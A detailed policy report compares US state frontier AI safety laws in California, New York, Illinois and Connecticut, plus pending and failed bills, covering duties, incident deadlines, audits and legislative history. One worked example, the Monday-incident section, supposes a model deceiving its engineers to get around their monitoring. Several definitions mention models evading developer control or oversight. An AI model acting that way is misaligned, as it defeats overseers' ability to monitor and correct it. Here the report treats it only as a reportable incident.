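IAPP's tracker is the most convenient place to start counting frontier bills. It uses the code "F" for bills with provisions that apply only to foundation models, dual-use foundation models, frontier models or "general-purpose" systems. A bill can get an F without mentioning catastrophic risk or the 10^26 threshold, and it can also cover other systems. In March, 13 of the 55 active entries had an F, as did two signed laws, SB 53 and RAISE.

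The March list of 13 needs some adjustment to become a list of frontier proposals. One entry is a New York consumer protection bill concerned mainly with algorithmic discrimination, which does not belong here. Removing it and merging the two versions of the Illinois bill leaves 11. The March list also lacks two Illinois bills, SB 3444 and SB 315, the second of which became law. Massachusetts needs a second entry because its Senate passed a frontier text in July that is much stricter than S 2630. Adding these three entries and the two signed laws brings the total to 16.

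| State | Bill | Main duties on developers | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act (A 6453B, amended by A 9449) | Same core duties as California | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Same core duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted July 2026 |
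| Illinois | SB 3312 / HB 4799 | Published framework, incident reports | Failed |
| Illinois | SB 3261 / HB 4705 | Public safety and child protection plan, incident reports, audits; also binds large chatbot providers | Failed |
| Illinois | HB 3506 | Safety protocol, risk assessment at least every 90 days, yearly audit | Failed |
| Illinois | SB 3444 | Safety protocol and transparency report in return for protection from liability | Failed |
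| Connecticut | SB 5, section 2 | Whistleblower protections only | Enacted May 2026 |
| Massachusetts | S 2630 | California's text, reproduced | Not enacted |
| Massachusetts | S 3228, part of an economic development bill | Core duties, yearly audit, repeated outside evaluations of models | Passed Senate; in conference |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Safety protocol, outside audit | Not enacted |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Catastrophic-risk duties, child protection plan | Not enacted |
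| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Catastrophic-risk duties, child protection plan | Not enacted |
| Utah | HB 286 | Catastrophic-risk duties, child protection plan | Not enacted |
| Vermont | H 341 | Foundation-model duties combined with rules on automated decisions | Not enacted |
| Virginia | HB 713 / SB 365 | A single type of duty, by IAPP's coding | Not enacted |

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that S 2630 reproduced the text of California's SB 53, but that most of the other pending bills added something new. The additions were similar from state to state. Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah and one of the Illinois bills all paired catastrophic risk with a published plan for protecting children. Michigan's bill was closer to the first version of RAISE. In early 2026, then, there was some reason to expect two or three competing designs, but not fifty.

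Steptoe's tracker recorded all four Illinois rivals to SB 315 as failed by August 3. The evidence is less direct for Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. Brennen wrote in early July, when most legislatures had finished for the year, that a handful of states had introduced bills like California's and New York's and that only Illinois was about to enact one. In October, the American Enterprise Institute still named only California, New York and Illinois.

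Massachusetts is the only state that could soon enact a fourth full statute. Its House passed an economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on July 8 (Massachusetts General Court, *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, 2026). The Senate replaced the text on July 24 with its own version, which includes frontier provisions. The House version has none, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Steptoe marks the bill as passed by both chambers and lists the frontier duties underneath, so readers could easily think both had agreed to them.

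A committee of six legislators has been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. In earlier years the bill might have died when formal sessions ended in the summer, but new rules let a bill in conference pass in the fall or at year-end, as AIM (2026), an association of Massachusetts employers, told its members. Mendelsohn reported that as of December 3 the talks were still stuck. The session ends on January 5, 2027, when unfinished bills lapse.

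### Whether Connecticut is a fourth state

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 in May 2026, six weeks before Illinois enacted its law. Engine wrote that SB 5 "regulates frontier model developers", but the same article called Illinois the third state to enact frontier safety legislation, when it would be the fourth if Connecticut counts. Law firms have described the act in similarly broad terms. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) lists "frontier model governance" among its subjects.

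Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contains the act's frontier provisions. They use California's thresholds and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, but their only purpose is to protect employees who report danger.

- A frontier developer may not have a policy or contract that lets it punish an employee for whistleblowing that state law already protects. It also may not let managers retaliate against safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk.
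- By January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must set up a channel through which those staff can report such dangers anonymously. It has to keep them informed of what it does in response and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.
- A frontier developer must tell these employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

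The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of California's maximum, though the attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply.

The section does not require developers to publish a framework or a transparency report, or to report incidents to the state. If a developer in Connecticut lost control of a model and people were injured as a result, it would not have to report this to the state under this section. The section describes the four kinds of event that California calls critical safety incidents, but only to identify the protected employees, who are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such events.

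People who read the act closely gave it a narrower label. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) refers to "frontier AI whistleblower protections", and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) uses nearly the same heading for an earlier version of the bill. Brennen wrote that Connecticut had taken one narrow provision from the California and New York model and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

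Three laws are therefore built on the shared template, and four states have at least one statute specific to frontier developers. Connecticut's retaliation ban took effect on October 1, 2026, three months before New York's law and the first of Illinois's duties, making Connecticut the second state, after California, to have frontier provisions in force.

Connecticut also made slight changes to the definitions it borrowed from California. Its definition of catastrophic risk omits a model evading the control of its developer or user, which California's includes. Its definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that only intends to train a model above the threshold. Neither change is likely to affect companies much, because the only duties concern employees.

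### What share of state activity this is

| Measure | Three full statutes | With Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 50 states | 6% | 8% |
| Share of the 16 frontier proposals | 19% | 25% |
| Share of all AI laws enacted since the start of 2025 | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The last row uses Brennen's count of 159 AI laws for 2025 and 109 for the first half of 2026, plus the Illinois law, signed five days after that count closed. It excludes data center laws. Treating New York's amendment as a separate law would raise the shares to 1.5 and 1.9 percent. The shares will fall a little once the laws from the second half of 2026 are counted. The sixteen proposals are probably an undercount, since neither tracker covers everything filed after March. A longer list would lower the percentages in the middle row.

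Taken literally, the warning of fifty states writing fifty sets of frontier rules has not come true, and 39 states do not appear on the list at all. Frontier statutes make up only about one in ninety of the AI laws in totals like the one Sacks cited. The supporters' forecast has not been especially accurate either. Two states followed California's full template in a little over nine months, but both are large and have Democratic governors. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, which have Republican governors, did not become law. A national model ought to have spread further, although it has had only one full round of legislative sessions to do so.

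The low count is evidence against the patchwork warning, but how strong depends on how the laws differ. Where each law adds its own duties to the rest, the count is good evidence, because a developer has to handle three sets of filings and fees instead of fifty. So far, that form of the warning has not come true.

Conflicts work differently, because they arise between pairs of laws. Three laws make three pairs and fifty make 1,225, so the opportunities for conflict grow much faster than the number of states with laws. But even one conflict would be a problem for a developer subject to both laws, even if 47 other states had passed nothing. Conversely, fifty identical statutes would produce an alarming total without any conflict.

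A new law can also be costly without contradicting any of the others. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the Massachusetts Senate wants outside organizations to review leading models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. (Steptoe instead describes a risk report every 180 days, with an outside evaluation within 30 days of each.) Illinois requires a yearly audit, mainly of whether a company has followed its own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

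That difference doesn't force a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. OpenAI objects that the reviews would delay models, including some that could help defend against cyberattacks. If OpenAI is right about the delay, this statute could do more to create the predicted patchwork than all the failed bills in the table combined, though it would raise the number of full frontier laws only from three to four.

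## Where the three statutes agree and differ

A developer can comply with all three laws, as enacted, at once. Most of the differences are in how strict a shared duty is, so a developer that meets the strictest version also meets the others. The remaining differences are extra requirements. Developers must send separate filings to each state, disclose their owners and pay fees in two of the states, and pay for a yearly independent audit in Illinois.

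The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's amended RAISE Act as the State Senate published it, and Illinois's SB 315 as enacted.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models and developers | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | None of substance |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | None |
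| Framework | Ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics, from January 2028 | Nested |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Nested |
| Summaries of risk from in-house use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nested in timing, additive in filings |
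| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Nested in timing, additive in filings |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with special court remedies | None in the act | Yes | Nested |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 | Additive |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year | Additive |
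| Fees | None | Share of the state's costs | Share of the state's costs | Additive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Additive |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial regulator for ownership statements | Attorney general; emergency management agency for ownership statements | Additive |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize federal standards | General, including new reporting duties | No general power in the act | None yet |
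| Local rules | Barred on catastrophic risk | Not barred by the act | Barred on frontier models | None yet |
| Equivalent federal standard | Can replace incident reporting | Can replace incident reporting, with copies to the state | Can replace more duties, but only if it also requires audits | Potentially additive |

### The common core

The three statutes are most alike in what they cover. Their thresholds match, so a company has to work out only once whether it is a large frontier developer.

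The framework provisions are nearly as close. In each state a large developer must write, publish and follow a document explaining how it:

- builds national, international and industry standards into the framework
- sets and tests thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards based on those tests
- reviews the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
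- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- decides when to update the framework, and when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry all this out
- manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including a model getting around oversight.

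None of the states sets a minimum standard on any of these topics. A developer could choose a high threshold for danger and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it described them honestly and did what it had written. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with its reasons.

New York adds only that the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. The act doesn't define how much detail is enough, so New York officials could expect a longer document than California officials do. But a framework detailed enough for New York would also satisfy the other two states.

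Transparency reports work nearly the same way in all three states. Any frontier developer, large or small, must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the company's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of any outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the large developers' summaries in a machine-readable format, which a company can use for every state.

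A few smaller differences affect when the duties apply. None of the three states counts lending a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, and Illinois also exempts lending it mainly for research. A developer that gave a university early access for research might therefore owe a transparency report in California and New York but not in Illinois. New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. Only California's law includes an exception for strict conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

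Legislators borrowed language so closely that they copied some drafting errors. New York and Illinois both set a daily fine for operating a "large frontier model" without an ownership statement, but neither defines that term. New York also exempts in-house risk summaries from public records requests, but the exemption cites the law's transparency section, and the duty to submit the summaries is in the reporting section. The mistaken reference probably came from California's law, which puts that duty in its transparency section.

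### An incident discovered on a Monday

The enacted Illinois law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, the same as New York. California gives 15 days, and some published summaries wrongly give that limit for Illinois.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, when all three laws will be in force, engineers at a large developer discover from logs that a model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception occurred outside any test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is a critical safety incident in all three states, even though nobody has been hurt.

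| State | No imminent danger to life | Imminent danger to life |
|---|---|---|
| California | Tuesday, March 16, to the Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m., to an appropriate authority |
| New York | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m., to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m., to an appropriate authority |
| Illinois | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m., to the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m., to an appropriate authority |

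If no danger is imminent, a single report can satisfy all three states as long as the developer finishes it by Thursday morning and sends it to all four offices. All three states ask for the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved in-house use of the model. Illinois requires the first three in the report and lists the fourth for its reporting form. Emailing the same page to four offices is a small burden, though each state may design its own form.

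If there is also an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. All three statutes mention law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction, and none requires the agency to belong to that state, so one call to the FBI might satisfy all three. The developer should still send the ordinary reports. Illinois clearly imposes both duties. In California and New York the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some room to argue that the early warning replaces the later report, but a cautious company would not rely on that. The simplest course is to send every report to every recipient by Tuesday at 9 a.m.

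Real incidents are rarely so clear at first. Suppose the engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on Monday but confirm it only on Wednesday. Illinois counts from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so its report is still due on Thursday. New York counts from that point *or* from a determination that an incident has occurred, and a developer might argue that this gives it until Saturday. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which could move the deadline to March 18. Illinois is probably the strictest of the three here, even though its time limit is the same as New York's.

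Reporting early carries little legal risk. All three states let a developer amend a report when it learns more, and their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk do not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. Confidentiality is a bigger worry. Each state exempts incident reports from public records requests, but officials can pass them to other parts of government. Before doing so, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and similar risks, while New York's office "may consider" them. If a developer sends the same report to all three states, a disclosure by the least careful one exposes everything in it.

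### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for speaking up, or bind them by contract to keep quiet, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the frontier law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

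The Illinois law's provision for an internal whistleblower channel matches California's almost word for word, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal whistleblower duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features, but they distinguish it only from New York's.

California gives employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and can make it pay a winning employee's legal fees. California also protects warnings about any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including those below the 10^26 threshold, while Illinois protects only warnings about frontier models. Illinois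 lets employees take concerns to its emergency management agency as well as to the attorney general. Illinois also changed its general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*.

A company could meet both laws with one policy that combined the wider protection from each. It could exclude its New York staff, although a separate, weaker policy for one office might create more work than it saved.

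### The Illinois audit

Illinois's yearly audit is the largest difference between the laws. It has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In those two states, a developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it doesn't have to hire any.

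From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must retain an independent third party every year. The process has four steps:

1. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
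2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, take no notes and remove nothing.
3. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has *substantially* complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. The report also covers the audit's methods, the people who carried it out, and any conflicts of interest.
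4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The act requires a developer to retain an auditor during 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see the first report until well into 2029.

The third-party audit required in Illinois covers only the developer's compliance with one section of the act. That section contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, in-house risk summaries and misleading statements, but not the incident deadlines, whistleblower rules or ownership statements. An auditor may need to look at test results to see whether the company kept its promises, but does not have to run any tests or judge whether the promises were adequate. DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois as the first state to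 require third-party audits of AI models, and CSIS treated the requirement as a mandatory third-party evaluation of models. Both descriptions suggest more testing by outsiders than the act requires.

This could give developers a reason to promise less. A developer can much more easily pass an audit on "We will consider appropriate safeguards" than on a commitment to delay a model until it meets a numerical threshold. Developers must publish their reasons for any material change, which makes weakening an existing framework more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

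It is also unclear who can do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argued that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies have written such standards over decades. No equivalent standards exist for frontier AI frameworks, so the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

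The Illinois audit could also strengthen enforcement in California and New York, which do not require one. All three states prohibit a developer from breaking its own framework, and a developer will probably publish one framework for all of them. If an Illinois auditor reports that a developer skipped a promised safety review, the attorneys general of California and New York can use the published report as a lead for their own cases.

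### Ownership statements, fees and penalties

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York or Illinois, but California has no similar requirement. The filing is closer to registration than to a license, since neither the New York nor the Illinois act gives officials grounds to refuse a company that files the required information and pays.

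New York and Illinois require the same information in a developer's statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must also give its business names and offices and name three contact people. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year. Both require one sooner if the information changes materially, as it would when a private company sold shares to the public. Filing yearly in both states would satisfy both schedules, but the developer would still have to deal with two offices.

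A large developer covered by both laws would also pay both states. Each state divides the cost of administering its law pro rata among the large developers, without specifying whether shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. There are only a few such companies, so each could pay a sizable part of an office's budget. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, and for these violations the agency can impose it after a hearing, without going through the attorney general.

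Routine filings also add up. A developer on the default schedule will send each of the three states four summaries of in-house risk a year, or twelve in all, while a single national rule on the same schedule would require four. If all fifty states imposed the same duty, the total would be 200. Every state could receive the same summary, so most of the extra work would be clerical unless officials in different states asked different questions.

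Penalties for the main duties also accumulate across states. Each statute preserves duties under other laws, and none prevents the three attorneys general from suing over the same violation. A company's first failure to follow its framework could cost up to $3 million across the three states, and a repeat could cost up to $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois). For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, those maximums are 0.6 and 1.4 percent of annual revenue.

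### Replacing state duties with a federal standard

All three laws let developers meet certain state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the common procedure. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements. The developer then declares that it will follow that standard. From then on, meeting the federal standard satisfies the state duty, and failing to meet that standard violates state law.

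California and New York limit the exchange to incident reporting. New York also requires developers to send the state a copy of any incident report at the same time as they report to the federal government. A state officer could accept either a federal guidance document or a statute, so neither state would necessarily have to wait for Congress.

Illinois lets developers substitute compliance with a federal standard for a wider range of state duties, but on stricter conditions. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering the framework and audit duties as well as incident reports. The federal standard must meet all of the act's conditions, including a requirement for independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. These audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, although the state's own audit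 does not clearly cover incident reporting.

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours and imposed no other requirements. California and New York could both accept this rule in place of their own deadlines if it was aimed at catastrophic risk. Illinois could not accept it, even for incident reports, because the rule would not require audits. The developer would file one federal report, copy it to New York, and still file separately in Illinois. So a modest federal standard might make the three states less uniform than they are now, unless Congress also overrode their laws.

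Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may make courts less likely to find *implied* preemption, where a judge infers from a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law on the same subject. A state that accepts federal compliance looks less like an obstacle to a national scheme. That argument seems weaker for Illinois, which would not accept a federal scheme without audits. None of the three clauses would protect a state's law from express preemption by Congress.

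### Whether any requirements conflict

The three statutes do not truly conflict, because they forbid developers very little and none of the three states requires anything that the statutes forbid. All three ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois ban retaliation against safety staff and contracts that silence them. New York and Illinois ban operating without an ownership statement. Illinois also bans auditors who have a financial interest in the developer, and it bans payments that depend on the audit's result.

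The laws also help prevent future conflicts over what to publish. In each state, a developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

States could still interpret identical wording differently. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and its framework must explain how it decides when a model qualifies. One attorney general might accept an explanation that another rejected, but the developer could usually satisfy both by publishing more often, so the difference would be nested. New York's regulator has more scope to diverge, because it can consider new reporting requirements by rule, including information about what happened after an incident. Additive differences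 could therefore grow without new legislation.

### How other readers classify the laws

Law firms disagree about whether the three statutes are converging. Davis Wright Tremaine saw a common state-level model emerging, citing the laws' shared definitions, thresholds and structure. DLA Piper found their scope and substance "very similar", with Illinois's audit requirement as the prominent exception. In the Skadden alert *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote that Illinois was adding to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws", and stressed that the audit requirement went significantly beyond the other two states' laws.

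The firms hardly disagree about what the statutes contain. They disagree partly because Skadden's phrase covers AI laws of every kind. The rest of the disagreement depends on how one views the audit, a real burden that only Illinois imposes. Developers would have to pay for the same audit if Congress adopted the Illinois law nationwide, so the cost comes more from a stricter rule than from having three sets of rules. That would change if a second state required a different kind of audit, since a developer might then need two sets of auditors following different instructions.

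Dunne (2026), writing at George Washington University, went further than the firms that saw a common model. He wrote that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York combining incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois adding the audit. The shared text supports some of this, but his account separates the laws' roles too sharply, because all three cover both transparency and incident reporting. If the states had planned the laws together, they might also have agreed to accept one incident report for all three, or one ownership statement for the two states that require one. Copying explains the texts at least as well as coordination.

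CSIS compared nine frameworks, using material up to June 2026. Six were state bills: the three that became full statutes, California's vetoed SB 1047, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills. The others were the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS found that the frameworks agree on how to govern a frontier model but disagree on what to govern. All nine include a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some form of publication, but they differ on which businesses have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count, and how much harm makes a catastrophe.

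The agreement comes partly from how the texts were selected. CSIS chose state bills with a similar structure and left out those in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that paired catastrophic risk with child protection. Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence the same legislators. The method also records mainly whether a framework contains a measure, so a strict version and a lenient one can count as agreement. Some details also need checking against the statutes. For example, CSIS contrasts a 72-hour deadline in RAISE with California's severity-based tiers, but the amended RAISE Act has the same 24-hour tier as California.

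The three enacted statutes agree on all four of CSIS's questions of scope, and their remaining differences concern method: how fast to report, whom to tell, and whether an outsider must check. This is the reverse of the pattern CSIS found in its wider sample. Differences in method are easier for a developer to handle than differences in scope. If the laws differed in scope, a model could count as a frontier model in New York but not in California, and the developer would have to check each state's definition every time it trained a new model.

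## How New York and Illinois adopted the template, and why other bills stopped

New York and Illinois arrived at nearly the same text by different routes. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 and nine months later replaced most of it with California's wording. Illinois legislators considered several competing bills in early 2026 and chose a version of the template with a yearly audit added. Similar bills stopped in other states, most visibly in Utah, where the White House intervened.

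### New York rewrites its own law

New York is the best test of whether California's text spread, because its legislators had already passed their own bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* compares that bill with the final law.

In some respects the original went well beyond any state law now in force. It banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

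After the bill passed, trade groups pressed Governor Hochul to veto it. The Chamber of Progress said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

Governor Hochul signed in December and explained her decision in an approval memo. According to Cooley, she set out her concerns there and made her signature conditional on legislators agreeing to chapter amendments in 2026. The sponsors probably could not easily refuse, since she would likely have vetoed the bill otherwise.

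| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Compared with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing in all, and over $5 million on a single model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Now the same |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or a model distilled from one | Over 10^26 operations | Now the same |
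| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | Now the same |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Deployment banned | No ban | Now the same |
| Yearly audit | Required | Not required | Now the same |
| Transparency report for each model | Not required | Required | Now the same |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Closer, but higher for repeat violations |
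| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Ordinary deadline still shorter |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Further away |
| Ownership statements and fees | None | Required | Further away |
| Oversight | Homeland security division | Financial regulator, with broad rulemaking power | Further away |

The change from a computing-cost threshold to a revenue threshold matters most for young, well-funded labs. A company that had spent $300 million on training but sold very little would have had all the duties under the June 2025 bill. Now it would have only the lighter ones until its revenue passed $500 million.

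Legislators also dropped the clause on distilled models, which are trained on the output of a larger model. CSIS thinks the sponsors wrote that clause with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind, and suggests legislators removed it because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. A simpler explanation is that they were matching California's definition, which had no such clause.

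The amendment also strengthened parts of the law by adding California's transparency reports, regular summaries of risk from in-house use and lower casualty threshold. But any developer would surely prefer the final version, which has no deployment ban or audit requirement and sets fines at a tenth of the original amount. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also predicted that the closer match with California would make it somewhat easier to comply in several states.

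Copying California doesn't explain the whole amendment, though. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so a governor who wanted only to match it would have kept New York's protections for employees, contractors and company officers. Removing them weakened New York's law and made it less like California's, which looks more like a concession to the bill's critics than an effort at uniformity. California also has no equivalent of the ownership statements, fees and rulemaking power, but developers are unlikely to have asked for those. Hochul seems to have started from California's text and bargained over other provisions as well.

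### Illinois chooses among rival bills

Illinois legislators started later and had two enacted laws to copy from. On February 3, 2026, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3312, which was close to California's law. It even required the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions, as California's law does, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). A day later, Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly.

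In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a third bill, SB 3261, which covered both catastrophic risk and child protection and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

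Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444, OpenAI's preferred bill, required very little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that in law on highly dangerous activities, a victim typically doesn't have to prove a company's intent or recklessness. SB 3444 would have required that proof, which would have been very hard to find. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to giving developers near-total protection in return for publishing a weak plan. The bill would also have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

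None of the three bills passed under its own number. Capitol News Illinois reported that in April, senators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and talked privately with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield. As a shortcut, they then used SB 315, which had already been through committee and a second reading. It had been pending since January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert. On May 11, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with a frontier AI law.

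It isn't entirely clear where that text came from. A Transformer report, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), described SB 315 as a new version of SB 3261, the bill Anthropic had supported. But SB 315 has the title, sponsor and reporting agency of SB 3312, and it has no child protection plan. Its audit duty resembles one in SB 3261, so the negotiators most likely took Edly-Allen's framework and added the audit.

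More changes followed within days. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* attributes them to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. One change added ownership statements and fees. California's law has neither, so Illinois legislators, who were already copying from California, almost certainly took these from New York's amendment, which Hochul had signed two months earlier.

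According to LegiScan, the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on May 27, sixteen days after the new text first appeared. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans. Cunningham, who had sponsored the bill OpenAI preferred, and John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, both signed on as co-sponsors.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

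Legislators in California and New York had both tried to require outside audits and then given up. New York legislators dropped their requirement because of industry opposition, according to Transformer. The Illinois requirement met many of the same objections.

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Schweikert that audits are an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. The audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few of those he represents are likely to face it soon. Kudon replied that as the industry grows, $500 million will not be very much money. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, raised the stronger objection that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.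 Curran had asked on May 13 what would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

Kudon also complained that the audit broke a principle agreed at the start, that there would be "three states all following the same framework". His complaint is among the most direct evidence that some in the industry worked for matching laws rather than just welcoming them.

The audit survived anyway, for what look like three reasons:

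- OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to pay for audits, testified for the bill. New York's audit seems to have had no comparable support from the companies it would have covered.
- Legislators gave ground on the details. They specified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, and delayed the duty until 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* said would give the field about a year and a half to build up expertise.
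- The political mood had changed. In April Anthropic had declined to release its Mythos model to the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, used Mythos as an example of the danger.

I would put most weight on the first, but three states are too few to separate it from the others.

 The companies' support is also the one factor that clearly differed between Albany and Springfield.

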